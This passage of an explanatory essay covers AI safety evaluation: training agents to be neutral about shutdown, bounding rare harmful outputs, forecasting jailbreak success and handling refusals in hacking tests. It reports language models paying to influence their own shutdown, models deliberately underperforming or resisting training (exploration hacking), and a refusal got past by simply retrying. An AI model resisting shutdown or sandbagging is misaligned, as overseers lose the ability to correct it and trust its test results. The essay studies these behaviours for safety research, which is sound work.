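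If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Always asking would then be best again. However, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant sometimes defers less with limited communication than with none. Giving the user more information can also make the assistant defer less, unless the user ends up knowing everything the assistant does.

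Neth also objects that some agents might not want the information at all. The case for asking resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. A risk-averse agent, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, may refuse information that could mislead it, and so may an agent that doubts its own updating. Neth credits a referee with the reply that developers shouldn't build risk-averse agents if risk aversion makes them harder to switch off. Neth answers that many people are risk-averse and may want their assistants to be so too.

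### Choosing at random between shorter and longer runs

Designers can also try to make the agent indifferent to when it stops, whatever it believes about the human. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in a run of that length.

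Cullen and colleagues train this behaviour in small mazes. In one maze, the agent has two steps and can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button that delays shutdown by one step, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The agent goes through the same maze 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts. On the ith attempt, a coin worth c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most that a run of this length can collect, and λ is a constant below 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally attractive. The other factor penalises repetition. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, after ten long runs in a row the next long run earns 0.59 times the normal reward and a short one 1.69 times. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices can't simply alternate, so the best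 it can do is to choose each length half the time.

This training satisfies positivity by design. Both run lengths keep appearing in the record, so an analyst can compare the coins collected at each length, even though the agent is trained to ignore the difference. What happens after the run ends is still unobserved.

The researchers measure *neutrality* by the entropy of the agent's choice between two lengths, which is 1 when both are equally likely, about 0.75 when the agent picks one of them 79 percent of the time, and 0 when it always picks the same one. They measure *usefulness* by the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In new mazes, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, compared with 0 for agents trained on coins alone. Their usefulness was also higher, at 0.74 with both algorithms compared with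 0.67 and 0.64, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting.

The aim is for a deployed agent to accept the chances of shutdown as they are, not to ignore half of all requests to stop. Under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences should never give up points to change those chances. Suppose a run is equally likely to be short, with a score of 4, or long, with a score of 10, for an average of 7. The agent could give up 1 point to make the long run 90 percent likely, which would raise the average to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. An agent that maximises its average score would do this, but a neutral agent wouldn't, because its score would be lower whether the run was short or long.

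A later account of this work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, tests two language models on 500 written choices of this kind, after training them only on choices between runs of known length:

| Model | Probability of choosing a longer run, before and after training | Probability of paying to influence shutdown, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% → 48.7% | 62.0% → 29.7% |
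| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% → 50.2% | 41.8% → 22.7% |

Qwen's probability of paying fell from above one half to well below it, and Llama's, already below one half, fell further. Training therefore did more than make the answers more random, which would have moved both probabilities towards one half. But both are still well above zero, and these are small models answering questions about hypothetical tasks. The trained Llama model also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the subject.

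Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes good opportunities. In the maze with coins worth 2 and 4, a neutral agent collects 3 on average, when it could always collect 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100 and still get a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose their measure because an agent that prefers the longer run has a reason to resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, since they would act like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die. The experiments haven't yet tested that claim.

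## What a safety evaluation may conclude about an action it did not see

The shutdown tests measured how often models continued after being told to stop. Evaluators also look for much rarer actions, such as giving real help with an attack, and often finish without seeing one. They can then put an upper bound on how often the model takes that action under the test conditions.

### The limit after zero occurrences

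Suppose a model takes an action with the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, evaluators who saw nothing can reject p as too high, so the 95 percent upper limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99 percent confidence, −ln 0.01 replaces the 3, so the limit is about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the choice of confidence level can matter in small early trials.

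If an action never occurs in 3,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent. That would mean up to 10,000 cases in ten million uses, though the true number could also be zero. To lower the limit to one expected case in ten million uses, evaluators would need 30 million trials without an occurrence.

Evaluators usually test for many behaviours, and some clean results will be due to luck. If a model had 100 bad behaviours, each occurring in 0.1 percent of trials, and evaluators ran 3,000 trials for each, they would miss about five.

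A count of zero successes means little without the number of trials. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model's hacking ability, reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved a challenge at the highest level, "Elite". Zero successes in ten independent attempts, for example, would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 percent. Results at the lower levels don't help much in estimating the Elite rate, because GPT-6 Astra's success did not fall steadily with the difficulty label. It solved 63 percent of Easy challenges, 30 percent of Medium ones and 39 percent of Hard ones.

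The limit on how often the assistant might comply also doesn't show how much harm complying would do. Suppose the assistant refuses 3,000 flagged test requests and then receives ten million more. It might comply with up to 10,000 of them. If those answers scored 0.4 on average, compared with 0.5 for refusing, the total loss would be at most 1,000 points. If they scored −20, the loss could be as high as 205,000 points. If they scored 0.9, complying would raise the total score.

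### What the trials have to represent

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any medical trial with no recorded side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions also apply to safety evaluations of AI models. If a grader that catches every harmful answer finds none in n independent samples, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

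Trials are hard to count when evaluators sample many answers to the same prompt, as they often do. Suppose they sample 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, for 3,000 in total. If one prompt in 50 always produced the harmful answer, there would be a 55 percent chance that none of the 30 was such a prompt. For prompts that always produce the harmful answer, n is therefore 30, and the limit on their share is about 10 percent.

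The opposite design, with 3,000 prompts and one answer each, puts a bound on the average rate across prompts but gives very little information about any one prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much this design can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. They first generated one *greedy* answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each at random. A judge model decided which answers were harmful.

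| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a request with only safe answers would still have a 63 percent chance of counting as harmful. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on answers like Olmo's.

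Greedy decoding and random sampling are different policies, so an action that never appears in tests of one may still appear under the other. Top-p sampling can also reduce an action's small probability to exactly zero during a test, while the public service, using other settings, could still take that action.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 percent with the worst rewording. A clean result on the original wording would have been accurate, but almost useless for predicting what answers users would get.

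Finally, the limit applies to only one version of the model. If developers update the model and retest it with 300 prompts, the limit for the new version is 1 percent, however long the old version's record was. Carrying over the old limit assumes that the update did not change the behaviour.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early attempt to estimate small probabilities without millions of trials. They used very small models, of one, two and four layers, and asked how often a random input would make a given token the model's top-ranked output. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method they tested to 65,536 runs of the model,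 too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then reweighted them by how likely they were under the original distribution. This is *importance sampling*, the same calculation as inverse propensity scoring. Another group extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The better of these methods split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent.

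Both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling, and search did better overall. But if a search finds no input that produces the token, its estimate is zero, the same estimate the evaluator started with. Wu and Hilton also corrected each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real evaluation.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that search estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks the rare event into stages. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that have come closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them.

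This method had less bias, and it beat the recombination method on two of the three models when the scoring weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, the recombination method could score better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how serious each kind of error is. That seems right for comparing methods, but an evaluator who deliberately uses a method that overestimates should say so, or readers will mistake the caution for evidence.

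Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers from ordinary chat models. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then reweight the answers to match the original model. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered version does so half the time. 500 samples from the original would have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful answers, while 500 from the altered version would contain about 250. If those 250 had equal weights, each would count as 1/5,000 of an answer. Together they would count as 0.05 of an answer, and dividing by the 500 samples gives an estimate of one in 10,000.

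In tests by Angell and colleagues, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires positivity, with the altered version as the logging policy. They guarantee positivity by mixing some of the original's probabilities into the altered version's. This rules out structural violations, but practical ones can still occur. For example, if the original can give a kind of harmful answer that the altered version gives only one time in a million, 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will probably be too low.

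The accuracy check also can't confirm the smallest estimates, because it compared the method with ordinary sampling only on requests for which 10,000 samples contained at least one harmful answer. One of these small estimates put Phi-4's probability of answering a request harmfully at five in a trillion. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

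### Forecasting from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that each test prompt produces a given behaviour. The danger in a large deployment comes mostly from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include. The paper therefore extrapolates from the highest probabilities among the test prompts.

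Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one prompt in n gives the action at least that probability. One can forecast Q(n) for larger n by assuming that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, which extreme-value theory (the statistics of records and maxima) supports under fairly general conditions. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and under the power law it shrinks by the same third with every further tenfold increase in n, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst prompt among 100,000 is then 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7 percent, although no prompt in the test came near that.

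In the main experiment, the researchers forecast how likely several Claude models were to give particular pieces of dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 test prompts, then compared its forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

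The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. For safety, that difference may matter more than the average error. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key word. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

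To extrapolate, the method needs several prompts whose estimated probability of producing a compliant answer is above zero. In the smaller experiment, sampling 100 answers per prompt sometimes yielded fewer than ten such prompts, so the researchers had to sample 500. If a filter blocks every compliant answer, all the estimates are zero and there is no line to fit. The forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

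Angell and colleagues fed their own estimates into a similar forecast. They used 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Their test therefore measures whether the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for new requests.

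### Refusals in tests of ability

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a network. If the model refuses a task, that result is missing because the model never attempted it. Suppose a model gets 100 hacking tasks, refuses 40 and solves 30 of the other 60. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures reports 30 percent. One who leaves them out reports 50 percent, which assumes that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. Without an assumption about those tasks, the evaluator can conclude only that the model is able to solve between 30 and 70 percent of the full set.

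Evaluators should count the refusals as failures when they want to know what users will get from the model, since a user who gets a refusal doesn't get the hack, but not when they want to know what would happen if the model stopped refusing.

A model that refuses a task once may not refuse it again. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks in the British government's tests, but that trying again was enough to get past the refusal. When a model behaves like this, evaluators can fill some of the gaps in their evidence by repeating the task.

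Developers often test a *helpful-only* version of a model, which has not learned to refuse. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, which showed that it was unwilling but left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version tried but performed well below the level needed. Anthropic used a helpful-only version again when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for the same ability.

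Refusals can also be hard to spot, because a model might give a deliberately poor answer that looks like an honest failure. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The sample included transcripts from the final version, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. If a check like this found nothing, the rate of such behavior across the whole sample's mix of versions could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If the final version supplied a quarter of the transcripts, its own rate could be as high as 1.2 percent. Both figures assume that the grading model notices every case.

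In *Exploration Hacking*, researchers trained models to hold back, and those models then resisted later reinforcement learning. Training meant to reveal an ability therefore assumes that the model explores.

### From the unrestricted model to the released one

A test without refusals shows what could happen if the released model's safeguards failed, but measuring how often they fail requires a separate test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

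Even the remaining 8.5 percent is ambiguous. Every request may have an 8.5 percent chance of getting through, in which case someone who tries ten times has a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Or 8.5 percent of the requests may always get through and the rest never do, in which case repeating a request doesn't help. To tell which is true, evaluators have to send the same requests several times and report the results for each request.

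Safeguards can also change comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's hacking tests without safeguards, but the two performed about equally with them. A developer who tested only the protected versions would have missed that the newer model could do more if someone got past its safeguards.

Findings about what one version of a model can do are easiest to apply to another version when both share the same underlying network. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Mythos 5's abilities are therefore good evidence of what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed.

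A helpful-only version's failure on a dangerous task is reassuring only if that version is at least as capable as the released model. If it came from an earlier stage of training, or if removing the refusals damaged other skills, the released model might succeed where it failed. Evaluators can compare the two versions on harmless tasks that neither refuses. Suppose the released model solves 70 percent of ordinary programming tasks and the helpful-only version solves 55 percent. A poor result from the helpful-only version on hacking tasks would then be weak evidence that the released model would also do poorly. Equal scores on the programming tasks would make that evidence stronger, though the two versions might still differ in ability on harmful tasks.

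### What a report should state

For each action that did not occur in the test, evaluators should report that it was not observed, state the assumption used to estimate its value, give the range of possible values without that assumption, and describe a trial that would narrow the range. For the assistant, the unobserved action is complying with flagged requests. Always complying has a value of 0.70 if those requests resemble ordinary ones, and between 0.56 and 0.76 without that assumption. The trial of 384 compliant answers would narrow this range.

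Developers sometimes already report the upper end of what their evidence allows, which is more useful for deciding on precautions than a best guess. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It later classified the model as Critical.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a hacking evaluation with several gaps of this kind. It describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. Because that run's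 result is missing, the institute rightly counts successes among completed runs.

The rule for zero occurrences also applies to zero failures. The approximation 3/n is too rough for 12 runs, but solving (1 − p)¹² = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 22 percent on the failure rate p. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is therefore at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence, under the test conditions.

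Those conditions were favourable. The institute switched off the safeguards of all three models and states in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The gaps could be reported like this:

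| What the test did not see | Assumption that would fill the gap | Range without it | Trial that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run | It would have gone like the other 11 | 11 or 12 successes in 12 | Repeat the run |
| The models with safeguards on | The safeguards stop every attack, or none | 0 to 100% of runs | The same runs with safeguards on |
| A defended network | The defenders always notice, or never do | 0 to 100% of runs | Runs against a security team |
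| GPT-6.2 Astra without the head start | The extra access made no difference | 0 to 100% of runs | Repeat the runs with the error fixed |
| Damage from a real break-in | Real attacks would resemble past ones | No limit from this test | None that is safe; study past incidents |

Assuming that safeguards and defenders never help an attacker would narrow some of these ranges, but only for GPT-5.6 Sol. That model failed every time with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so it should do no better under harder conditions unless someone gives it a larger budget or better tools. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the assumption implies only that its success rate under harder conditions is no higher than its rate in the test, which may be 100 percent. Failure in an easy test therefore predicts how the public version will perform much better than success does.

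The trial with safeguards on would be the most informative about the public version, and it seems affordable. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed in all of 12 such runs, its success rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a success. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of the quickest original run at about $50, so 300 such runs would cost about $15,000. The testers would also have to try to get past the safeguards, as attackers would, and the 1 percent limit would apply only to the kinds of attempts they made.
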